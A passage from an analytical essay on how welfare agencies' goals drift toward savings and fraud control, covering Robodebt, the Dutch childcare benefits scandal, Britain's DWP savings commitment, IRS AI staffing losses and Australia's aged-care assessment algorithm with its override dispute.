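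In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$746m to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth A$1.751bn, which appears to include the repaid sums. A class action settlement added A$112m in 2021. The Royal Commission later published documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and two members of the class used them to seek an appeal against the settlement. The two alleged that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

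The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5m, of which A$475m is compensation and the rest pays for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered, which would give them an average of A$3,800 each before deductions. People who repaid false debts can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving harm, or submit evidence and ask for more. For the first time, relatives can also claim if they became mentally ill after a death that a false debt contributed to. Beach expects the administrator to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether the officials knew they were breaking the law.

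Robodebt was supposed to save the government money but lost money instead. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Shorten says the Royal Commission put the scheme's total cost at about A$971m and its net cost at about A$565m. The New Daily puts the cost at more than A$2.4bn. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government was never entitled to.

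In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Withnell engaged in corrupt conduct in 2015 and that Wilson did so in 2017 by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corruption. It referred no one for prosecution because the law prevents prosecutors from using key admissions it had obtained.

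The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which concern the stage when the savings entered the budget. It recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that ministers receive any legal advice on that question with the proposal. It also recommended that departments document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from compliance measures and give the finance department the data. If Human Services had written down the response rate it assumed in early 2015, finance officials could have compared it with the pilot results a few months later and cut the forecast.

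The government has since implemented the budget recommendations. The commission also asked it to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. That framework is still only planned, but agencies have gone on to automate other work, such as assessing older people for care.

### Did the software only serve ministers who wanted savings?

Much of Robodebt can be explained without blaming automation. On this view, ministers chose the goal and officials looked for a tool to achieve it. The governing coalition had listed budget control second among its priorities at the 2013 election. In July 2014 Kevin Andrews, then social services minister, proposed a committee on recovering public debts that would look at data matching and online services. In January 2015 Morrison announced that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme was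 "precisely responsive" to the agenda Morrison had communicated to the departments.

Other documents support the opposite view. The compliance branch proposed averaging in June 2014, a month before Andrews suggested his committee and six months before Morrison took over. In its minute, the branch recognised that averaging went beyond what the department's policy allowed, and recommended promoting the change as a way to spare employers paperwork. Officials were adjusting a rule to suit a process, much as Winner described. The sum that ministers later announced also came from the department's list of mismatches. The Royal Commission found that Campbell knew the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging.

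The order of the documents doesn't settle the matter, because the branch was already under pressure in 2014 to do more reviews. Most plausibly, there was a target because ministers wanted savings, and data matching determined its size and who had to pay. Ministers could have sought the A$1.1bn by cutting a benefit rate or pursuing other debtors, but they chose people with irregular wages because a computer could produce a list of them.

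Those with authority over the departments did not knowingly choose averaging either. Cabinet wanted the money, but the proposal its members read concealed how officials would get it. Morrison's case is less clear, because he had seen the advice about legislation. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why that advice had disappeared. In 2016 Parliament voted to remove a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, so legislators evidently favoured tougher recovery, but they never voted to let the government prove a debt by dividing a year's wages by 26.

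A different tool might not have prevented the harm. Human Services started a manual version of the scheme in July 2015, a year before the online system, and the use of averaging rose dramatically even though staff handled the cases. In 2017 the minister responsible for the department added a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt, but the unlawful debts continued. Averaging incomes did not require automation, but no one could have promised A$1.1bn in savings from 20,000 careful reviews a year. The savings target that Cabinet approved in March 2015 was based on the expectation that the online system, which did not yet exist, would do the work cheaply.

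## Fraud control in benefits agencies: the Netherlands and Britain

Australia's government attached a savings target to a list of mismatched records in 2015. The Dutch government had given its benefits department a similar but smaller target two years earlier, and British ministers have since set a much larger one. The benefits agencies in all three countries exist mainly to pay people what they are legally entitled to. But they can easily count the money they stop paying or get back, and they have no such figure for people who needed help and never received it.

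### Why fraud is easier to count than need

Data matching means comparing records that different bodies hold on the same person, such as a benefit claim and a bank balance. Once an agency has linked the records, each new comparison costs little and produces a list of people whose records disagree. Staff can work through the list and report how many payments they stopped and how much that saved.

Someone who qualifies for a benefit but never applies isn't on the list, because there is no claim to compare. If an official wrongly refuses a claim and the person gives up, the agency records only a refusal and lower spending. An agency could use the same technique to look for these people, for instance by searching tax records for low earners who claim nothing. But paying them would increase its recorded spending, which discourages it from looking.

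Suppose an agency gives two teams £1 million each. One team stops £3 million in overpayments, and the other finds £3 million in underpayments and pays it to the people entitled to it. Both teams correct the same amount of error, but the first leaves the government £2 million better off and the second leaves it £4 million worse off. A finance ministry that funds such teams out of their savings will expand the first and close the second, even if nobody there thinks overpayments matter more.

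Data matching can also widen an agency's mission. An agency that starts by matching records to get its payments right ends up with a list of suspects. It then needs investigators, who have to justify their cost, and more data would give them more cases. Winner described large systems that similarly sought missions to suit their capabilities, but a benefits agency also keeps its old mission.

Agencies also measure how well they pay people. According to the Dutch finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025), the benefits department has for years paid more than 99.9 per cent of allowances on time each month. This helps people who depend on the money. But managers can hardly improve on that figure, and it doesn't show whether the amounts were right or who never applied.

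### The Dutch benefits "machine"

The Dutch department now pays about €22bn a year to more than six million households. Childcare allowance, which began in 2005, is one of its four allowances. Each monthly payment is an advance on an amount the department settles later, so even careful parents may have to pay something back.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, traces the later scandal partly to the law that set up this system. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the department would have to work like a machine to pay so many allowances, and that exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it.

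Until 2011 the department's computers were so poor that staff could check claims only after the award, sometimes five years later. This left honest parents unsure whether they could keep the money and gave fraudsters time to disappear. According to the inquiry, the department concentrated on payment from 2005 to 2008 and turned towards fraud in 2009. Its priorities therefore began to shift before it had computers that could check many claims in advance.

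The harshest rule also predated those computers. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost. If the department found that a parent had not paid all of this contribution, or had made a mistake in the paperwork, it could set the whole year's allowance at zero and demand all of it back. Dutch courts upheld this "all or nothing" approach until October 2019.

Suppose childcare cost €11,000 in a year, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parent paid only €900 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate rule would cut the allowance by the unpaid share of the cost, about €91. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the full €10,000. If officials thought the parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the debt in 24 equal monthly instalments of about €417. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their car or their home.

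The rule also meant that an officer who found the missing €100 could record a recovery about 110 times as large as under the proportionate rule, for the same work. Hans Blokpoel, a senior official at the tax administration, told the inquiry that on the tax side the usual response to a mistake was to correct it.

### The fraud scare of 2013

In spring 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare allowances. The fraud affected how the department treated every allowance, including those for childcare, which the gang had not claimed. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, told the department's staff that enough was enough, promised parliament more checks before payment, and warned that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money. The episode resembles Winner's crisis pattern, except that the gang was real and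 officials had not exaggerated a threat to win support.

The computer system introduced in 2011 could make these checks on a large scale. Its classification model used several dozen indicators and learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. Staff then checked the applications it selected and could ask for more documents. An "incorrect" application might contain a lie or only a mistake, so a tool that ministers wanted for catching fraudsters could also select people who struggled with forms.

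One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory and had lasted from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Nationality is convenient for a model because it is already in a register. An official would learn much more about a faulty claim from knowing whether the parent had misunderstood a childminder's contract, but no register records that.

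Some of the worst treatment didn't depend on the model. In August 2013 the tax administration set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue people who organised fraud, such as dishonest childminder agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the benefits department often stopped the allowances of every parent who used it, then asked them to prove they were entitled to the money. In February 2014 Blokpoel told his fellow managers that 80 per cent of the people affected were "bad" and 20 per cent "good", figures he later told the inquiry were assumptions. The director general accepted the approach.

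That month the managers also decided that reasonable doubt, rather than serious doubt, was enough to stop an allowance. They decided to add CAF's files to the sources used to choose whom to check, so one unproven suspicion could lead to further checks.

In CAF's eleventh case, the department acted on little evidence. On 10 April 2014 it decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents who used the same childminder agency. Inspectors did not visit the agency's office until late May, and fraud investigators and prosecutors then concluded that there was no evidence of fraud there. Even if the managers' guess had been right, about 60 of those parents would have been innocent.

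The Ministry of Social Affairs also used repayment demands to regulate childminder agencies, although the allowance was meant to help parents pay for childcare. It wanted to force bad agencies out of business, partly by stopping payments to parents whose records contained errors, which would cut off the agencies' income. Officials knew beforehand that about 80 per cent of the agencies kept no timesheets, so they were bound to find errors. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister who approved the plan, later said he had seen recoveries as an unfortunate side effect of the benefits system, not as an instrument.

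### A department that had to earn back its budget

By the end of summer 2013 the finance ministry had agreed what officials called a business case, under which the benefits department received €25m for extra checks but had to recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Its managers ran the department on this basis until 2019. A ministerial committee on fraud, chaired by the prime minister, Mark Rutte, wanted a business case for every new anti-fraud measure across the government.

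One witness admitted that "fraud business case" had been a poor name, because the money came from regular work such as rejecting applications from people who didn't qualify. The department could therefore meet its fraud target through this work, without detecting any fraud.

The clearest sign that the department's working goal had changed came in late 2018, when managers moved staff from handling parents' objections to carrying out checks so that the department could complete the business case. In December Agaath Cleyndert, on her second day as the department's director, had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. An objection gives a wrongly accused parent a chance to get money back, but upholding one brings in nothing for the department. When it couldn't do both jobs, the department gave priority to the checks because they counted towards its target.

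An advisory committee later said that the business case had led to a form of moral corruption. Weekers told the inquiry that the business case would have been fine if managers hadn't treated it as a target, and Rutte said that hard targets in such work were unwise. In late 2013, Rutte's committee had softened a letter to parliament to say that deliberate fraud differed from honest error and that the authorities should act proportionately. The stated goal had become more lenient, but the benefits department's working goal stayed harsh. The inquiry found that Rutte's committee had almost no influence on what the department was doing by then.

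It is harder to say whether any principal chose the harshness. Weekers knew about the business case but said he hadn't known how the department would achieve it. He and his successor denied knowing that the department stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents. But elected politicians had demanded toughness, and two coalition agreements had promised it. The House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, a February 2024 summary of the second inquiry's findings, concludes that MPs "actively contributed to tough fraud policy" and warns that the patterns behind the scandal persist. Politicians knowingly made fighting fraud a higher priority, which is goal revision. There is no sign that they decided to put the department's target ahead of parents' objections, so that part looks like drift.

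The state might have prevented much of the harm by paying childcare providers instead of parents. The Ministry of Social Affairs spent about three years preparing to replace the allowance with this kind of direct funding, but the government dropped the plan in April 2018 and chose to improve the existing system.

### Compensation for Dutch parents

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to its answers to parliament's finance committee (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The whole redress operation had cost about €6.9bn, 276 times the €25m that the department had to recoup each year.

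Nobody knows exactly how many parents the department wronged. A quick first check turned away 14,805 people whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. But the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved and internal emails and memos, reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without being victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

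In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for redress, called that account incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose allowance the department had stopped because they supposedly hadn't answered its letters. Palmen wrote that the postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. She refused to reopen the assessments because that would delay redress and alarm parents who had been promised certainty. Like the IRS and Robodebt, the Dutch department had held a missing reply against people, and its records were too incomplete to show later who had failed to reply.

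Compensation for further losses, such as a lost home or income, is slower. More than 20,000 parents had applied for it by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. But Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation most parents choose for these claims was completing about 300 a month in September and needed to reach at least 675. The ministry's online service can make an offer within a month, about three times as fast as the foundation, but four out of five parents prefer the foundation, where they can tell their story.

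Counting parents also leaves out their families. The government is still working on measures for victims' children who were taken into care, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026). In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling a week later in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). If other children win similar cases, the cost will rise again.

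### Britain's savings commitment

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has committed to gross savings of £14.6bn from fraud, error and debt work by the end of the 2030–31 financial year. *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026) gives this figure. It is a written parliamentary question from the Conservative MP Ben Spencer, answered by Lilian Greenwood for the department. "Gross" means before costs such as the wages of up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff. As in the Dutch business case, the total can include savings from honest mistakes as well as from fraud.

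The department is also extending Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check Universal Credit claims that seem likely to be wrong. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the claimant may be receiving too much or too little, or may have committed fraud. A review can therefore help claimants who are underpaid, which makes it a better tool than a search only for debts.

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the department send banks an "eligibility verification notice" asking them to look for signs that a claimant may not qualify, such as savings above the Universal Credit limit. The department doesn't get access to full bank statements, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026). The Act is an example of a mission expanding through data matching, since banks now help to check benefit claims. Unlike Robodebt and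 the Dutch group stops, however, it was debated and passed by Parliament.

In November 2026 the department was testing a machine-learning model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that staff would make all the decisions and that the test raised concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* described an earlier hearing at which the department told MPs that its AI would learn from past cases and admitted that the AI was biased. Such a model may repeat officials' past choices of whom to check, as with the IRS's audit records.

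Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. Greenwood replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The reply is consistent with the November test, because a model can select a claim for review and the official who reviews it can then pass it to investigators. But MPs need figures for the reviews to know whether a model selects some groups too often, since a later investigation, even if fair, cannot correct the selection.

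Staff in the Netherlands also checked the applications that the model selected, but human decisions weren't enough of a safeguard. A claimant's protection depends on the standard those staff apply and the penalty for a small mistake.

The department's fraud rate has fallen to 2.2 per cent, its lowest level since the pandemic, from a peak of 3.0 per cent in the financial year ending in 2022. Greenwood presented this as proof of strong controls. Some of the fall may reflect the end of the pandemic, and the 2025 Act is too recent to explain much of it. Still, the fraud rate is a better measure than recoveries because it improves when the department prevents a wrong payment, even though there is then nothing to recover.

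### Underpaid and unclaimed benefits

Ministers have set a savings target and a deadline for the work on overpayments, and have assigned thousands of staff to it. A savings commitment cannot include a similar target for correcting underpayments, because paying people what they are owed raises spending. A Targeted Case Review that finds £50 a week in overpayments therefore helps to meet the £14.6bn commitment, but finding an underpayment of the same size does not.

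Unclaimed benefits are even less visible. The department's Pension Credit Claim Reviews check whether pensioners who already receive this top-up to a low income are getting the right amount, so they miss people who have never applied, however poor they are. Official figures on "fraud and error" cover underpayments as well as overpayments. MPs at the earlier hearing raised underpaid pension credit and disability benefits, which shows that an overseer can ask about need even when the savings figures don't measure it.

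The Dutch business case was just as one-sided, because the department got no credit for finding a parent who was owed more. If the department had also been judged on how quickly and accurately it settled objections, moving staff away from that work in 2018 would have looked like a failure instead of a way to meet a target.

### Protecting public money is also the law

Defenders of fraud control can reply that none of this is drift, because legislatures want agencies to protect public money and have said so in law. Parliament put fraud, error and recovery in the title of the British Act. Even the first Dutch inquiry, which condemned the department's methods, counted preventing and tackling fraud as part of administering benefits lawfully. A gang that uses fake addresses to collect allowances takes taxpayers' money meant for people in need.

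This reply is right about fraud control itself. Hiring more investigators or collecting more data from banks is not drift if legislators knowingly approved it.

But the goal in law is to pay people the right amount, and fraud is only one of the ways that amount can be wrong. A duty to prevent fraud doesn't require an agency to meet a savings target by delaying decisions on objections, or to reclaim €10,000 because €100 is missing. It also doesn't make underpayments less important.

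If fraud keeps falling, the British department would have to meet more of its £14.6bn commitment from honest mistakes and old debts, or ministers would have to accept a smaller total. The department could report the shortfall as good news if its goal were still accuracy, but a savings goal would give it a reason to look harder at people who had only made a mistake on a form.

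## Whether staff, auditors and courts can correct the system

An agency whose working goal has drifted can return to its stated goal only if someone notices the change and has the skill and authority to work differently. Caseworkers used to be well placed to do this because they met the people affected and could often depart from routine when it led to an absurd result. An agency that automates caseworkers' decisions may lose this ability to correct itself before it discovers the need.

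### From caseworkers to system designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and judge for themselves how a rule applies. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they still handle each case, but a computer structures their decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases, and most of the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer questions from the public.

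In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion passes from caseworkers to software designers, who have to interpret the law before any case arises, as in Denmark. A caseworker's mistake harms one person, and a colleague may judge the next case better, but a designer's mistake affects every similar case until someone changes the software.

Even a legislature may have to wait for a system to be corrected. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the agencies had cancelled payments unlawfully. Brookes explains in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that Parliament had changed the law but the agencies had not updated their procedures and computers, and more than 1,000 people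 wrongly lost payments. The agencies accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

Automation can also remove the evidence of its own errors. Suppose a tool gives too little help to 100 of 1,000 applicants, and most of those 100 have early dementia. If caseworkers can override the tool and they correct 60 of these cases, the agency has 60 records with reasons, and an analyst could see that dementia keeps coming up. If caseworkers can't override it, the agency hears only from people who complain, and people with dementia are among the least likely to complain. The tool would then look more accurate in the agency's records than it did when staff could correct it.

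### Staff losses at the IRS

An agency can also lose the people who understand its systems. The IRS had 10 AI uses in its inventory in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, though some of the increase came from listing older projects late. GAO reported that between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of the unit's staff. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its people. Another team, under the chief technology officer, lost half of its staff and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects.

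These staff losses came from resignations, dismissals and a hiring freeze during wider cuts to the IRS, not from AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for some of the lost staff, FedScoop reported. That will be difficult if the IRS has to shelve its audit-selection model because no staff are left to do the audits, as one official feared.

Officials also warned GAO that fewer audits would mean less data for training models. This matters most when Congress changes the tax law and taxpayers start making different mistakes. A model trained on old audits would keep flagging the old mistakes until the agency retrained it on new audits. An agency with too few auditors therefore finds it harder to adapt when lawmakers change what they want, even if it has plenty of software.

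GAO also found that the IRS had no process to ensure that its AI investments contributed to agency-wide goals. More than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory lacked an explanation of how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency, and the inventory omitted some tools for building criminal cases. With such records, an overseer would struggle to show that a tool had shifted the agency's priorities. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to report how each AI use serves its strategic goals, but it had not yet identified which skills it lacked.

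AI may replace some lost expertise. The IRS is developing tools that explain its old computer code, some of it in a 60-year-old language, and rewrite it in a modern one. If the tools work well, the agency could update its systems faster when the law changes, but it would still need people who can tell whether the new code follows the law.

### An aged-care assessment that assessors cannot change

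At the IRS, an official usually decides whether to pursue an audit that a model recommends. Since 1 November 2025, assessors in Australia have had to accept the level of ongoing home support that an algorithm assigns to an older person, even if they think it is wrong.

The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire for people seeking government-funded care. An assessor interviews the person, which can take up to three hours in a complex case, and enters the answers. The assessor may also use some of the 11 clinical tests in the tool, which cover matters such as mobility, memory and depression. Files that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe how the algorithm then works:

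1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. It considers how well the person's existing help meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors" that make the case more complicated than others with similar needs.

The resulting classification determines how much funding the person can receive. A separate algorithm rates how urgent the case is. The rules made under the Aged Care Act set out the first two steps but not the regression equations used in the third.

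Assessors can also write notes in their own words, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If an assessor notes that the daughter who cooks all of a woman's meals is about to move abroad, that can shape the woman's support plan, but it can't increase her funding unless one of the structured questions also captures it.

Officials had a good reason for wanting assessors to have less discretion. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told a Senate inquiry that people with similar clinical needs often received very different help under the old system, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors put about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Differences in health could explain some of that gap but probably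 not all of it.

An algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, so it can make decisions more consistent. But those results can still be too low for everyone with a certain condition. The department's main evidence on this came from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the trial data mainly as a basis for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding. Its review did not cover whether the system could replace human decision-makers.

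The consultants also noted that assessors had rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The department nevertheless cited the 22,000 assessments in its prepared answer to how anyone could know the algorithm would be right without clinical judgement. The trial had shown that assessors could collect the data, but it had not shown that nobody would need to correct the results. The department later changed the algorithm using more than 200,000 further assessments, but Aged Care Insite pointed out that no studies had tested how well such assessments predict the services people go on to need.

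The software still had an override button, which assessors could use to recommend residential care or certain short-term services. The department planned to monitor its use and raise unauthorised overrides with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts. According to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, an audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), those contracts are worth A$1.5bn over five years. This made an override a possible breach of guidance by a contractor, when the department could have used it as evidence that an experienced assessor disagreed with the tool.

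The department also said it would monitor the algorithm's results, and promised a "supportive and educational approach" to overrides. But at the Senate hearing, officials could not say how often assessors had challenged a result. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the assessors were for. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that they checked that the information was accurate, and that their decision was "to run the algorithm".

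This is close to what Bovens and Zouridis described, except that the tool's designers did not gain the discretion that the assessors lost. Lynda Henderson, one of those designers, felt "fury" that the tool had become a prescriptive algorithm, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. Pugh said the government decided to remove the override while preparing the 2024–25 budget. Ministers therefore made the choice knowingly, which looks more like goal revision than drift. It is less clear that legislators understood the choice, since many later tried to reverse it.

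### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation of the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how their answers led to a classification.

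The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people a route to review, plain-language explanations, and access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman wrote that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had argued in an internal email that it was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. Both could be right, since even a simple model is opaque to anyone who can't see its equations. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce the results.

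The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or count how many people received a wrong one. Requests for review give some indication. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 and completed 181, of which 24 led to a different decision. Later figures from Aged Care Guide, apparently for the same kind of review, show a much higher share of decisions changed, with 132 varied or set aside and 92 affirmed. Another 215 requests had been withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so none of these figures is an error rate for the tool. But they show that the department itself changed some of the system's decisions when it reviewed them.

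The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who reviews the whole system, had made a broader criticism in July. The home support programme's stated purpose is to help older people stay independent at home, but the *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) says it has become increasingly focused on "managing demand and rationing finite resources". This amounts to a finding of goal drift, although the inquiry lists the algorithm as only one of the causes, along with long waits and charges that rise with a person's needs.

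The Inspector-General argued that rationing may not even save money, because a year of residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 and a year of support at home about A$30,000. Keeping someone at home probably saves less than that difference, since people in residential care tend to need more help. But a department that tracks only its home-care budget would miss the cost of someone moving into residential care early.

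The government has promised a review route for exceptional circumstances, which should start in January 2027, and an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, which should reach parliament in the first half of that year. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation to let officials substitute their own decision.

By early July, the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, then promised a mechanism of his own. The bill has since stalled, and Aged Care Insite reported that Labor had moved to shut down debate on it. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also called for an override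 in November, but cautions that an override would not fix the scoring itself.

The department has started adding a way to edit completed assessments. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* thought this avoided deeper questions about the tool. Editing helps if an assessor entered a wrong answer. But if the answers are right and the classification is still too low, an assessor could raise it only by entering a false answer, which would also spoil the data the department needs to improve the algorithm.

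### Do reviewers correct automated advice?

An override is useful only if officials use it well, and one common worry is that they trust computers too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision about teachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They also saw information that cast doubt on the prediction.

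In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. In the second, people were more likely to accept advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert to discrimination.

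These results count against the idea that people defer to computers in particular, but they don't show that people catch a computer's mistakes. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether they do in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission. About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from an AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

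They probably could not have prevented it, because a single rejected applicant doesn't reveal a bias that only appears across hundreds of cases. An aged-care assessor is better placed, because after three hours in someone's home the assessor knows things the algorithm never received and can recognise a wrong result without statistics. Both studies also used hypothetical cases, in which nobody faced a backlog or a manager who disliked overrides. Real reviewers may do better because they know more, or worse because they have less time. Human checks did not prevent the wrongful debts in Robodebt or the wrongful stopping of payments by the Dutch benefits department, where staff worked to the same low standard of proof as the system.

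An agency probably needs two kinds of review. Caseworkers who know the individual can correct single decisions, while analysts with access to all the results look for patterns. Removing caseworkers' power to override the system weakens both, because the analysts lose the record of what the caseworkers corrected.

### Dutch and South African courts

Someone who gets no help from the agency can go to court, but this did little for Dutch parents accused of misusing childcare allowance. The highest court for these disputes, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, accepted that the law required the benefits department's all-or-nothing rule. If part of a parent's contribution was missing, the department could reclaim the whole allowance, and the judges did not consider whether that was fair.

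The judges had some reason to read the law strictly, since parliament had passed it without the proposed hardship clause. The Dutch constitution also forbids courts to strike down acts of parliament as unconstitutional. But in October 2019 the same court decided that the department could take account of what parents had paid and reduce its demands, after long treating the law as leaving no room to do so. In its own review in 2021, the court conceded that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

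The High Court in South Africa took a different approach to the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income. Regulations introduced in 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the automated result as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government records. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else.

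The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the budget by billions of rands. Although some of those who lost the grant may no longer have qualified, the government had estimated its target group at about 18.3 million people, so such a large fall should have made officials suspect the checks. A treasury that looked only at spending might have seen the fall as a success.

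The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those authorising the automated checks. It judged them against the constitutional right to social assistance, rather than asking only whether the agency had followed its own rules. The government appealed, and the case was before the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026, so the ruling may be overturned.

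### Why some overseers look beyond the system's terms

The two courts applied different law. South African judges can measure a regulation against a written right to social security, while Dutch judges had to find fairness within the statute itself. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Dutch court changed its position without a new statute.

The way each case reached the judges probably mattered as well. Dutch parents appealed one at a time, so each file looked like a dispute about one family's paperwork. The South African organisations challenged the regulations themselves, with figures for the whole country. A judge is more likely to consider a grant's purpose when shown that millions of people have lost it than when shown a single missing receipt.

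Access to information also helps explain why Australia's Ombudsman accepted Robodebt's rules in 2017 but criticised automated systems in 2025 and 2026. In 2017 the office relied on departments that misled it. By 2026 the Royal Commission had exposed that failure and published standards for automated decisions, and the Ombudsman could hold the health department to them. But by then the office also had a different head and a public scandal to learn from, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to better information.

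An overseer's mandate can also affect what it examines. The Inspector-General of Aged Care describes her main objective as seeing the government achieve its stated ambitions, so she judged the programme against its purpose by asking whether people were staying independent for longer. By contrast, the inspector general for the IRS treated the no-change rate as a key metric when judging the agency's models. Both were independent of the agencies they examined, so independence alone does not stop an overseer from adopting an agency's measures.

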